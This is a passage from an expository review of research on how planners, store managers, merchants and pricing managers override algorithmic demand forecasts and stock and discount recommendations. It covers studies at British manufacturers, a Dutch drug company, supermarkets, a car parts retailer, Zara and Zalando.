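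A forecast can also become a sales target or a negotiating position. The pharmaceutical company preferred to forecast too high, although its forecasters said accuracy was an important goal. Fildes's 1994 study of product managers at a multinational found that 92% thought company politics influenced their forecasts. The pressure can also push forecasts down. In a survey of US companies the same year, Sanders and Manrodt found that about 70% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, presumably because beating a low forecast is pleasant.

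Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to have planners first estimate the most likely sales and then, as a separate step, adjust for the costs of having too much or too little stock. The second step belongs in the optimizer's objective, where anyone can see and question the costs, because adjusting the forecast itself hides them.

### A drug company in 35 countries

Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee studied a pharmaceutical company with headquarters in the Netherlands and local offices around the world. Each month, a program at headquarters tried a range of statistical models on each product's sales and picked the one that had recently done best. About 50 local managers then gave their own forecasts, which differed from the model's in about 90% of cases (Franses and Legerstee, 2011, *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*).

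*Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009) shows that an expert's adjustment was largely predictable, and that the expert's own earlier adjustments carried about three times as much weight as the model's past errors. Someone who had added 10% last month was likely to add something similar this month. News about a tax change or a competitor's shortage arrives irregularly, so overrides that reflected such news should be hard to predict from earlier ones, and most of these therefore seem to have been habit.

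Franses and Legerstee (2010) conclude in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* that expert forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, because the experts gave too much weight to their own contribution. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) reports the same result for forecasts from one month to many months ahead, though the loss of accuracy was smallest for distant months. These results are less favorable than those from the three British manufacturers. One likely reason is that the Dutch company refitted and reselected its models every month, which left the experts less to correct.

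Franses and Legerstee also disagree with Fildes and colleagues about the size of adjustments, but their result is compatible with large adjustments helping. Fildes and colleagues measured how much each adjustment improved on the software's forecast. Franses and Legerstee related the expert's total error to the average distance from the model, for each country and product category, and found that experts who stayed closer to the model had smaller errors. If a drug's sales jump about unpredictably, the expert's forecast will tend to be far from both the model's forecast and actual sales, even if the expert's changes were sensible.

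Of the 42 experts who answered a survey by Boulaksil and Franses, 22 said they did not use the model's forecast when making their own, so they were not adjusting it. They tended to believe that the model persistently missed important variables.

Franses and Legerstee tested that belief in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?* (2013) by adding the experts' past judgments to the statistical models as extra variables. If the experts had been responding to something that the models regularly left out, this should have improved the forecasts. On average it did not, although it could help where a model performed poorly. Franses and Legerstee conclude that the experts' knowledge was, on average, not tied to variables that the models systematically omitted. Some experts may still have known about one-off events, which past judgments would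 not help anyone predict. Such knowledge resembles the schedulers' temporary facts, which are seldom worth the effort of adding to a model.

### The pooled analysis

Four British companies and one Dutch drug maker are a narrow evidence base. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes and colleagues, *International Journal of Forecasting*, April 2025) pooled about 147,000 publicly available forecasts from six studies and analyzed them in the same way.

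Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the SKUs, and the results varied between data sets. The findings on direction held, as increases were more likely to make a forecast worse and decreases typically improved it, especially when large. An article by the same researchers, *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), covers six data sets and reports that smaller adjustments changed performance less. The finding on size therefore held in a milder form, with small adjustments making little difference either way.

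The claim that adjustments help on average looks weaker than it did in 2009. But the finding that they helped for "just over half of SKUs" only counts products, and one override that prevents an enormous error may be worth more than several that each add a small one. A result near half also doesn't mean that planners are guessing. Random changes to a reasonably good forecast would make it worse much more often than better, because a change helps only if it goes in the right direction and not too far.

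A bigger problem for the defense of overrides is that Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin give a large error in the previous forecast as an example of what can prompt an adjustment. A single large error often reflects only an unusual month.

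In the promotion experiment, too, participants paid most attention to facts that should have mattered less, such as the size and timing of the last promotion. In a later version of *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, participants also saw the average sales increase from past promotions. They misinterpreted this average, and the other information distracted them from it.

### Correcting, averaging and restricting adjustments

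A company can respond by correcting the planner's forecast or by changing how planners work. Fildes and colleagues tried both in the 2006 working paper. They fitted their correction formula on the earlier part of each company's data and tested everything on the rest.

The correction multiplies the planner's change by a weight based on past performance. For the manufacturers' increases, the best weight was 0.45, so the formula keeps slightly less than half of each increase. If the software forecasts 100 and the planner enters 140, the corrected forecast is 0.987 × 100 + 0.45 × 40, or about 117. For decreases the weight was 0.99, and a cut from 100 to 60 stays at 60. The retailer's planners did worse, and their increase from 100 to 140 becomes 97, below the software's own forecast.

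Another method simply averages the software's and the planner's forecasts. A third cancels the smallest half of the changes. Fildes and colleagues also calculated what would happen if better information removed half of the wrong-way changes, which they picked at random. No company could do that in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which changes are wrong, but the calculation shows how much such mistakes cost. The mean errors on the later data were:

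| Forecast | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Planner | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Average of the two | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Fitted correction | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |
| Smallest half of changes canceled | 45.1% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 27.0% |
| Half of wrong-way changes removed | 35.0% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 21.7% |

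The fitted correction did best overall. Averaging reduced the damage from increases but also halved the decreases, which were mostly sound. Small changes are the least reliable, but forbidding them did not help and often hurt, because it also cancelled small decreases that went in the right direction. A ban may still be worthwhile because it saves planners' time, but these results give no reason to expect it to improve forecasts.

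Averaging the model's and the expert's forecasts works better when they err in opposite directions. If the model forecasts 100, the expert forecasts 140 and customers buy 115, the errors are 15 and 25, but the average of 120 misses by only 5. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) reports that a weighted combination of the two was usually the most accurate at the Dutch company. Experts with more experience, and those who departed only modestly from the model, deserved the most weight.

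Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners may put less effort into their increases, or double them in advance, if they learn that an automatic correction formula will halve them. They add that training could change planners' biases and leave the formula out of date. The weights therefore need to be re-estimated regularly.

More people have recommended requiring planners to record their reasons for adjustments than have measured the effect. In a survey of 149 mostly US forecasters, 69% said their companies did this, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of their four companies did it effectively. Three of the forecasting systems had a field for notes, but planners used it so inconsistently that they could not explain their own past changes from it. Fildes and colleagues argued that choosing a reason from a standard list might discourage small, poorly justified changes, but they did not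 test the idea. A usable record would also help a company learn from past promotions and decide whether to add a promotion calendar or a better feed of customer orders to the model.

There is better evidence for giving planners feedback. In September 2007, the Dutch company brought its experts to headquarters, showed them how they had been behaving and explained how the statistical program worked. *Do Experts' SKU Forecasts Improve after Feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2014) compares their forecasts before and after. In the following three months, the experts stayed closer to the model and their accuracy improved substantially. Three months is short, and sales may have been easier to predict then, but the change fits the earlier diagnosis that the experts had been giving their own views too much weight.

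### Machine-learning forecasts

Many companies have since replaced simple smoothing methods with machine learning, which can use prices, holidays and weather as well as past sales, so planners have less to add. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied planners' changes to such forecasts at a large European grocery retailer, using 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. On average, the changes did not improve accuracy, and planners' optimism made some forecasts worse, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the researchers' university.

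Planners also react differently when they know a forecast comes from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional model to an AI system. With both kinds of forecast, managers lowered those that had been too high and raised those that had been too low. They made larger corrections after errors when the forecast came from AI, even if both systems had performed equally well. McKinley and colleagues attribute this to disappointment, because people expect more of AI. The managers also made smaller changes as the algorithm improved, so they were not simply hostile to it.

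Unlike many participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, these managers kept using the algorithm after seeing it err, but changed its forecasts more. The study's summary does not report whether the changes made the forecasts more accurate. John Aloysius, one of the researchers, recommends that people step in only when they know of a special event that the system does not account for, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor's supply problems.

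Other researchers have tried to use planners' knowledge while taking less of their time. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) presents a method that minimizes human involvement and performs about as well as more traditional forecasting methods. It saved 38% of planning time in an online experiment. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a method called Human-Guided Learning, in which planners give their judgment to an algorithm that learns how much weight to put on it. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this was more accurate than letting planners adjust the forecast directly or correcting their adjustments afterwards. The method builds planners' judgment into the model but does not record the facts behind it.

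Companies still involve planners in forecasting. In late 2025, a team from the computer maker HP described in the practitioners' journal Foresight how it combines machine-learning forecasts with human input for 18,000 SKUs in more than 170 countries.

### Accuracy and profit

Nearly all of this research measures accuracy rather than earnings. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment on profit at a chain that sells car spare parts, where an algorithm sets stock levels from a demand forecast. Letting merchants override the forecast before the algorithm used it raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The data covered 17,476 products from 96 suppliers and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix.

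This is stronger evidence for overrides than any of the accuracy studies provide, although it comes from one company. It need not contradict them, because the merchants may have known more about demand than the planners in the other studies, or may have used the forecast to make up for something missing from the algorithm's objective. For example, a merchant might enter 12 when expected sales are 10 because a customer who cannot find a brake part switches to a competitor for good. This makes the forecast less accurate but may still make the company money.

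## Store managers and merchants who change stock decisions

The merchants in that experiment changed a forecast, and the algorithm then calculated the stock. In many retail chains, people change the stock decision itself. The software proposes how much of an item a shop should order, or which items it should stop carrying. A store manager, or a merchant who buys a group of products for the whole chain, then accepts or overrides the proposal.

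### How the software sets an order

An automatic replenishment system tracks the stock of each item in each shop and proposes an order whenever the shop can place one. Suppose a supermarket sells about 20 packs of a ready meal a day, deliveries take two days, and the next chance to order after today is in three days. That next order will arrive in five days, so today's stock and today's order together must last until then. The system forecasts sales of 100 packs over those five days.

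It then adds safety stock, and the amount depends on the costs of ordering too much and too little. If a pack earns €2 when it sells and loses €1 when the shop throws it away, one more pack is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above one in three. The shop should therefore carry enough to meet all demand two times out of three. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 packs, that takes 13 packs on top of the forecast of 100. With 50 packs already in the shop, the system proposes 100 + 13 − 50 = 63, or 72 if the supplier ships only full cases of 12.

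Operations researchers call the middle step the newsvendor calculation, after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy. It includes the profit on a sale and the loss on waste, but not the work of getting 72 packs from the truck to the shelf.

### Supermarket managers who ordered early

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) used orders, shipments and checkout records for 19,417 item-store pairs across five stores to study how managers at a supermarket chain changed an automated system's order proposals. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones, so goods arrived earlier than the system had planned.

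A system that tries to keep stock low will schedule deliveries just before customers want the goods, when the aisles are full and the checkouts need staff. Suppose it schedules 300 cases for Friday and 100 for Tuesday. The staff can shelve 200 cases a day in normal hours, and each further case costs €1 in overtime. Holding a case in the shop costs 5 cents a day. If the manager moves 100 of Friday's cases to Tuesday, the three extra days of storage cost €15, but the shop saves €100 in overtime. The system's objective includes the €15 but not the €100, so it scores the manager's plan as worse.

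Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred the managers' motives by testing which features of an item predicted that a manager would order it early. The predictors were how much a case holds compared with the item's average sales, how much shelf space is free, how many similar products the store carries, how uncertain demand is, and how badly the expected weekly pattern fits actual sales. The effect of free shelf space suggests that managers wanted to save labor, since staff can put early cases straight on the shelf if there is room but must otherwise carry them to the back room and out again. The effect of uncertain demand suggests a second motive, since early stock is most useful when sales are hard to predict. The researchers concluded that the managers were improving on the system by accounting for two things it ignored, the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-filled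 shelves.

The researchers then built a rule that changes the system's proposals by learning from what the managers had done. The idea comes from Edward Bowman's 1963 management coefficients theory. Bowman argued that experienced managers tend to be right on average but inconsistent from one decision to the next, so a formula fitted to their past decisions can do better than they do. The rule did better than the managers here, spreading the handling work more evenly with a similar amount of stock.

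Franses and Legerstee tried something similar at the Dutch drug company by adding experts' past judgments to the statistical models, but on average it did not help. The supermarket managers were probably easier to learn from because they were responding to a weekly cost, whereas the drug company's experts often acted out of habit.

However, the rule will go out of date if the store hires more night staff. An engineer could instead add the overtime cost to the objective. In the example, moving *x* cases costs €0.15*x* and saves €*x* until *x* reaches 100, so the optimizer would move 100 cases, or fewer if the crew grew. Either way, a more even workload saves money only if the chain adjusts its staffing to match.

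Some of the costs that managers act on may not be real. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) examines the LCBO, Ontario's government-owned alcohol retailer, where store managers make the inventory decisions. It estimates the costs that managers seem to have in mind, part of which is specific to each manager. If that part is a misperception, it substantially reduces profit, because it raises storage and ordering costs while hardly changing how often stores run out of stock.

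A manager who orders as though storage were very expensive may have a tiny back room or may just dislike clutter, and the orders would look the same. Van Donselaar and colleagues could be more confident that the cost was real, because the early orders followed features of the items in ways that fit a cost the chain pays. The LCBO could remove the managers' quirks by having its headquarters place all the orders, but headquarters processes the stores' sales figures with a one-week delay, so it would be deciding with older information than the managers have.

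### Cutting the order after the shelf runs empty

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* documents a kind of override that is much harder to defend. It covers 20,787 ordering decisions on 472 packaged meats and ready meals in three stores of an upmarket European supermarket chain. In each store, one employee per product group confirmed or changed the system's proposals. These employees earned a fixed salary and a bonus based on the store's annual profit, so they had no obvious reason to want anything different from what the chain wanted.

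Employees cut the system's proposed orders about 15% of the time when the item had not run out in the past week and about 21% of the time when it had. After the researchers allowed for proposal size, item type, season and other factors, a recent stockout still raised the chance of a cut by about 2 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 8.6%.

Employees ordered less of items that had just sold out, which the researchers attribute to censorship bias, the tendency to treat sales as demand even when an empty shelf has held sales down. Suppose a shop starts the day with 12 packs and sells the last one at two in the afternoon. A good replenishment system projects the earlier sales rate to closing time and estimates that customers would have bought 20. The employee sees that 12 packs sold, thinks an order for 20 is too much and enters 12, and the shelf runs empty again the next day.

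Employees were even more likely to cut a proposal that was large compared with the shop's recent orders, but cuts that followed a stockout did more harm. The predicted chance of a new stockout was 37% when an employee cut the order after a recent stockout and 15% when there had been no recent stockout. Part of that gap would exist even if nobody cut the order, because an item that has just sold out is more likely to sell out again. The estimates suggest that the cut raises the risk further.

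To see whether a company could use this finding, the researchers collected data from two more stores a year later. Employees there made 842 cuts, and 154 of them led to a stockout. The researchers simulated three rules for blocking cuts and estimated the extra profit from avoided stockouts and the extra cost of holding and wasting stock. The average profit on a unit was 4.14 times its holding cost, so the table multiplies the profit gain by 4.14 to put it on the same scale as the cost:

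| Rule | Cuts blocked | Blocked cuts that had led to a stockout | Profit gain | Gain × 4.14 | Rise in holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block cuts smaller than the average cut (8 units) | 549 | 111 | 0.60% | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Block cuts larger than the average cut | 293 | 43 | 1.34% | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Block cuts made after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | 1.05% | 4.3 | 1.0 |

Blocking small cuts would have lost money. This agrees with what Fildes and colleagues found when they canceled small forecast adjustments. Blocking only the cuts that followed a stockout would have affected 15% of all cuts and avoided a third of the stockouts, for a gain about four times the cost.

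The rule relies on a fact already in the system and needs no information about the employee's thinking, so it is much harder to evade than a reason code. But 77 of the 128 cuts it would have blocked did no visible harm, and some of the employees who made them may have known that demand was about to fall. The researchers suggest that an on-screen warning might be enough, as it would leave the employee free to go ahead, but they did not test this.

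### A trial in Chinese convenience stores

Managers can also have a good deal to add when the system is very simple. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a chain that introduced automatic recommendations in some stores but not others. The algorithm was a basic moving average, which forecasts sales as the average of recent days' sales. Chong (2026), in *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, an article from Xu's university, adds that the chain was medium-sized, operated in mainland China and stocked about 1,000 items per store, and that about 20 stores used the system for more than six months in 2019.

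Stores with the system improved their service level, a measure of how reliably customers find an item in stock, by 2.9% without holding more inventory, by ordering sooner and in smaller amounts. Suppose a shop sells three bottles of soy sauce while it waits for a delivery. A manager who reorders when four bottles remain, and buys 20, has one left when the delivery arrives and holds about 11 on average. A manager who reorders at seven bottles and buys 14 also holds about 11 on average, but has four left when the delivery arrives. Sales and revenue did not fall, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering, down from 72 minutes a day to about 45.

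The managers often overrode the recommendations. They ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended, and in interviews they said they expected a rise in demand that the system had not yet detected. A moving average responds slowly to such a rise. If a heatwave doubles sales of cold drinks from 10 to 20 a day, a seven-day average has reached only 13 after two days. Chong lists heatwaves among the reasons for overrides, along with large orders of snacks and drinks for corporate events at stores in business districts. For slow-moving items, managers tended to postpone the recommended order because they worried about overstocking.

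An earlier abstract of the project, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, was more critical of these overrides and attributed them to behavioral biases. It described a "compliance trap" in which managers overrode the algorithm most when its forecasts were good, and followed it more closely when its forecasts were poor and their own judgment would have been most valuable. It suggested that managers trust themselves when demand is easy to predict and turn to the algorithm when it is hard. In the published article, Li and colleagues instead conclude that managers' discretion complements the algorithm, so a small retailer can do well with a basic one.

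The trial is not enough to tell which of these readings is right. It compared stores where managers had the system with stores where they did not, so the 2.9% is the combined value of the recommendations and overrides. To measure the value of the overrides alone, the chain would have had to carry out some recommendations unchanged, as Zalando did with prices. The managers' accounts in the interviews are plausible, but an employee who cuts an order after a stockout could give an equally plausible one.

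Both readings may be right about different items. A manager who orders extra water in a heatwave is using information that the moving average lacks. The case for postponing slow items is weaker, because the manager rarely knows anything about next month's demand for shoe polish, and a formula can weigh the risk of excess stock more exactly. Better forecasts would make some of the useful overrides unnecessary. A weather feed costs little, and a chain could flag stores near offices, but somebody would still have to find out about a particular company's party.

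### Car parts that merchants would not drop

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) made the comparison that the convenience store trial lacked. They studied a retailer of car replacement parts, where a software tool flagged parts for removal from particular stores. Merchants could override the tool and keep a part on the shelf.

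The experiment covered 4,397 parts and 2,815 stores. For each part, the company randomly chose about 15% of the stores where the tool had flagged that part and followed the tool there. In the other 85%, it followed the merchant's decision. This let the researchers compare the same part in similar stores with and without the merchant's involvement. They calculated profit as the margin on units sold minus the cost of holding the stock, which the company put at 25% of the part's purchase price.

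The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Holding costs may explain how. If the 25% holding cost is a yearly rate, a part that the retailer buys for $40 costs $10 a year to keep in one store. With a margin of $15, it has to sell at least twice every three years to cover that cost. A merchant who remembers a customer wanting the part last spring may keep it even if it sells only once every four years. The researchers repeated the analysis with holding costs of 20% and 30%, and without the most extreme results, and reached the same conclusion.

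Merchants lost money on mature parts, whose sales had leveled off, and on declining ones, but they made money on parts whose sales were still growing. In most of the robustness checks, their gain on a growing part was two and a half to four times their loss on a mature or declining one. They lost money overall because they had far fewer growing parts. The estimates are consistent with roughly one in ten parts still growing.

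Local knowledge should matter more when the sales history is short, because software has less to learn from. Suppose a part will sell once every two months on average in a given store. If sales occur at random, there is a 14% chance that nobody buys it in the first four months, in which case a tool that uses only sales data could not distinguish it from a part that will never sell. After two years, the chance of no sales is about one in 160,000, so a part that still has not sold is almost certainly a poor seller.

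Before a new part has any sales, a merchant can know, for example, how many cars of the relevant model are on the road and when they will be old enough to need the part. Suppose this knowledge is as informative as six months of sales data. The best estimate would then give it two thirds of the weight after three months of sales, but only a ninth after four years. A merchant who always gives it the same weight will do well with new parts and badly with old ones. The experiment found this pattern but did not test this explanation. Because the algorithm was confidential, outsiders cannot tell which facts about parts with growing sales it lacked.

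A merchant could object that the experiment counted each part's own profit but not the goodwill a store loses when it lacks a part, which would be a missing cost like the supermarket's shelf-stacking labor. Kesavan and Kushwaha checked one version of this objection, that a part may help to sell other parts, and their results held up. A lasting loss of goodwill would be harder to detect. But goodwill does not easily explain why keeping a growing part paid for itself and keeping a declining one did not, unless merchants overestimate the goodwill at stake for old parts.

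The retailer could let merchants overrule the tool only on parts whose demand is growing, rather than allow all overrides or forbid them, as Amazon did with many of its buyers. Or it could build what the merchants seem to know into the tool, for example by forecasting demand for a new part from the number of cars that use it.

The later experiment on spare parts appears to contradict this one, since merchants' changes to the forecast raised profits. Growing products cannot easily explain the difference, because only about 3% of the products in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* were growing. Unless those few earned far more than the rest, the merchants must have raised profits on established products too.

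The results may differ because the merchants stepped in at different points. In the later experiment, they estimated sales, and the algorithm still weighed those sales against the cost of holding stock. In the earlier one, they replaced the algorithm's decision, so a merchant who judged demand well could still lose money by giving too little weight to the $10 a year holding cost. Every override in the earlier experiment also kept a product that the tool would have removed, and merchants may be reluctant to drop products they once chose. No experiment has yet had the same merchants make both kinds of override on the same products, which would show how much of the difference comes from each.

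## Discount managers at Zara and Zalando

Fashion retailers deal with slow stock mainly by cutting its price, because a coat that nobody buys this winter will be worth much less in spring. Zara and Zalando both use software to set these price cuts, and both let managers change them. Zara's records show when managers changed the software's prices. Zalando also ran experiments that blocked some of its managers' changes at random, which show how much money the changes made or lost.

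### How Zara's software sets clearance prices

Zara holds a clearance sale of about two months after each of its two selling seasons. It almost never discounts during the season, so when a sale begins it has hardly any data on how customers respond to lower prices on the articles in stock. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes the software that Caro and Gallien built with Zara's pricing team to deal with this problem.

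The software forecasts how fast each article will sell at each possible price. It uses the size of Zara's original purchase, the article's age, its latest sales rate, the remaining stock and the size of the markdown. Remaining stock matters because the last few pieces are usually the least attractive. The software first estimates how customers respond to markdowns from earlier years' data, then updates that estimate as the sale goes on. An optimizer plans prices for all the remaining weeks to maximize revenue, including what wholesale buyers pay for the leftovers. It ignores the purchase cost because Zara has already paid for the stock. Zara applies only the current week's prices, then reruns the calculation with new sales figures.

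The model's constraints reflect how shops work. Staff have to find each article and put a new sticker on its tag, and the signs can show only a few prices. Zara therefore sets one price for a whole category, such as all basic skirts that cost between €24.99 and €35.99 during the season. Prices can never rise, and articles that have shared a price must keep sharing one. A skirt that used to cost more can never become cheaper than one that used to cost less. From the beginning, the model included much of what a shop manager knows about carrying out a price change.

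Before Zara had the software, country managers followed an informal rule. They divided the remaining stock of a category by its current sales rate, and if the stock would outlast the sale, they cut the price. This keeps leftovers low but may not maximize revenue. Suppose a country has 1,000 skirts left. At €16, Zara would sell 700 and pass the other 300 to a wholesaler for €2 each, which brings in €11,800. The old rule leads to a price of €10, at which Zara would sell all 1,000 for €10,000.

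Caro and Gallien tested the software in Belgium and Ireland from January to March 2009. It proposed prices for 12 of the 20 women's product groups in Belgium and for the other eight in Ireland, while managers priced the rest as before. Caro and Gallien used seven other Western European countries to measure how the two sets of groups normally compared. With the software, Zara recovered a larger share of the stock's full-price value, 2.7 percentage points more in Belgium and 2.6 in Ireland, which raised clearance revenue by about 6%. In the eight groups of cheaper, more fashionable clothes, the software earned more while selling less of the stock, 80% in Ireland compared with 90% in Belgium, where managers set the prices.

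Zara's managers could reject the software's prices during the test but mostly accepted them. The main exception was one Irish product group. In the third week, the managers thought the proposed markdowns were too cautious and used their own prices. The software's forecast for those prices was 35% too high, so they suspected that it had been overestimating demand all along. In the following weeks, they chose their own prices for that group whenever the software's differed. As in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a forecast fail went back to their own judgment.

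### Seven sales campaigns

Zara had extended the software to its other countries by 2012. Managers had to use the system where Zara owned the stores, but they could change any price. Managers at franchise companies could ignore the system altogether. Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily because their bonuses rose with the revenue they generated and the test had gone well.

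Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined 374,366 pricing decisions from seven campaigns, from winter 2010 to winter 2013. Over that time, the number of countries rose from 56 to 84. In the winter 2010 campaign, managers responded to the recommended prices as follows:

| Countries | Followed the price | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara's own stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
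| Franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut a price when the software recommended leaving it alone. The median recommended markdown for a week was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was 19.9%.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca then looked for what made a departure more likely, allowing for differences between weeks, product groups and countries. One predictor was the figure from the old rule, the number of weeks a category's stock would last at the current sales rate. With each extra week, the probability of a departure rose by about 0.9 percentage points in own-store countries, from an average of 39%, and the changes became larger. Franchise managers reacted in much the same way.

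Each extra price category in a product group raised the probability that managers in own-store countries would depart from the software by 2.6 percentage points. It lowered the probability by 1.5 points in franchise countries, though that estimate is less certain. Franchise managers seem to have relied more on the software when they had more prices to set. When managers of either type departed from it, they tended to merge categories, which left them fewer prices to set in later weeks.

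Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were attached to their old rule, and they do not think the software ignored costs or incentives that mattered to the managers. But it may have left out one cost, because clearance stock takes up display space that a shop needs for the new collection. Caro and Gallien considered including the value of that space in the objective but thought it would be hard to estimate. Zara instead reduces the number of different prices as the sale goes on, so that shops can consolidate the stock. A manager who clears the racks early may lose clearance revenue but gain full-price sales of spring coats, and neither study counted those full-price sales. This would not explain why own-store managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set, so habit probably explains at least some of the departures.

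### Changing what managers see

The software's screen copied the old weekly reports, so it showed stock and sales speed prominently. In summer 2011 Zara added the measure that the optimizer was maximizing, clearance revenue as a percentage of the stock's full-price value. In summer 2012 it added beside this the manager's own figure for the same product group and week a year earlier.

Adding the revenue measure alone had no clear effect. After Zara added last year's figure, adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers, from 46.4%. A manager who sees "38" may not know whether that is good, but will understand it next to last year's 42.

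The franchise managers who had followed the software least raised their adherence by 15 points, while the most compliant quarter lowered theirs by almost 5. Some of that convergence would probably have happened anyway, because unusually high or low figures tend to move back towards the average. Zara also changed every manager's screen at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use the own-store managers as a comparison group, even though some of them had asked for the changes. They call their results on the two changes preliminary. Clearance revenue improved over the same years, but the study cannot show how much of this came from higher adherence. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average.

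The changes to the screen gave the software no new information, and no one at Zara randomly blocked managers' prices, so the study does not establish how much the departures cost. Zalando's experiments address that question.

### How Zalando's managers change a price

Each week, Zalando's optimizer uses demand forecasts for a product in one country to choose its discount there from a fixed set of levels between 0% and 70%. This is mixed-integer optimization, in which some variables are limited to discrete values and others can take any value in a range.

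The products affect one another through the revenue target. Suppose a pair of shoes costs Zalando €50 and sells for €100. At full price, 10 pairs sell, for revenue of €1,000 and a profit of €500. At a 20% discount, 16 pairs sell, for revenue of €1,280 and a profit of €480. Full price is more profitable, but if the country is short of its revenue target, the optimizer can give each euro of revenue an extra value of, say, 10 cents. Full price then scores €600 and the discount €608, so the optimizer chooses the discount. It adjusts that extra value until the whole country meets its target, which lets it solve each product separately. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* calls this approach Lagrangian decomposition.

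The guardrails limit discounts and weekly price changes because forecasts are least reliable at prices far from those a product has had before. If the best discount for a sweater is 40% according to the forecasts, but the sweater is now at 10% off and the guardrail allows a change of 10 points a week, the optimizer can raise the discount only to 20%.

A category manager then sees the result and may replace it. Category managers specialize in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and follow trends that the software cannot easily track. But an average category contains about 39,000 products, so they choose the ones they think they can improve. Pricing managers in each country approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall discount level suits the country's targets.

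Uniform discounts across countries and the rule that managers can only lower prices limit what a manager's knowledge can achieve. A manager who expects a jacket to become fashionable next month cannot raise its price, so the experiments don't test whether managers can spot products that are too cheap.

In the period Huelden and colleagues studied, overrides affected about 7% of daily prices. The affected products brought in 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit, so they earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the rest. Managers often step in because a product is selling badly and would have earned little anyway, so the low profit alone does not count against them.

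### Scoring an override in advance

Huelden and colleagues needed to predict which overrides would do harm before anyone carried them out. They used Zalando's forecasts, which already estimate a product's profit margin at each discount. They ranked the proposed overrides by how much lower the predicted margin was at the manager's discount than at the algorithm's.

An override may score better than the optimizer's own price on the same forecasts, because the optimizer has to stay within its guardrails. A manager who puts the sweater at 40% off, for example, may reach a discount that has a better forecast but that a guardrail ruled out. Huelden and colleagues believe this is why some overrides work so well. The manager's confidence that an unusual price is safe is a form of private information, and the forecasts indicate that the price should be profitable.

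Other overrides may rank high only because the rest are worse, and may succeed because the manager knew something about fashion that the forecasts missed. The experiments cannot separate these from overrides that succeed because a guardrail is too tight. Zalando could loosen such a guardrail in its software, but a manager's sense of next month's fashion would be much harder to build in.

### Blocking the lower-scoring half

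The first experiment covered only the lower-scoring half of the proposed overrides, because blocking those was least risky for the business. These overrides involved 32,897 products in 12 countries. Huelden and colleagues blocked them in a randomly chosen half of the product groups for 15 days.

Blocking raised prices by about 30%, reduced the number of items sold by 65% and cut revenue by 60%. Profit rose by 237%. (The price figure is a difference in logarithms of 0.305, which corresponds to an ordinary increase of about 36%.)

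The 237% gain is relative to the profit the same products would have made with the overrides in place. Huelden and colleagues estimated that profit from the groups where they let the overrides go ahead. They divided the gain by the absolute value of the profit, because it could be a loss. A gain of 237% turns a profit of €100 into €337, but a loss of €100 into a profit of €137.

The published figures suggest that these products were losing money overall with the overrides. Huelden and colleagues also split the products at their median score. The gain from blocking overrides was 144% of what the lower-scoring part would have earned with them, and 477% for the higher-scoring part. A footnote explains that one part was making a profit and the other a loss. In money, the gain was 58% smaller in the higher-scoring part. If blocking gained €100 in the lower-scoring part, it therefore gained about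 €42 in the other, and with overrides the two parts would have made a profit or loss of about €69 and €9 respectively. The €69 was almost certainly the loss, since those overrides had the worst scores. Together, the products would then have gone from a loss of about €60 to a profit of about €82. The 237% therefore mostly reflects a few badly discounted products that stopped losing money, and it does not show how much the change was worth to Zalando as a whole.

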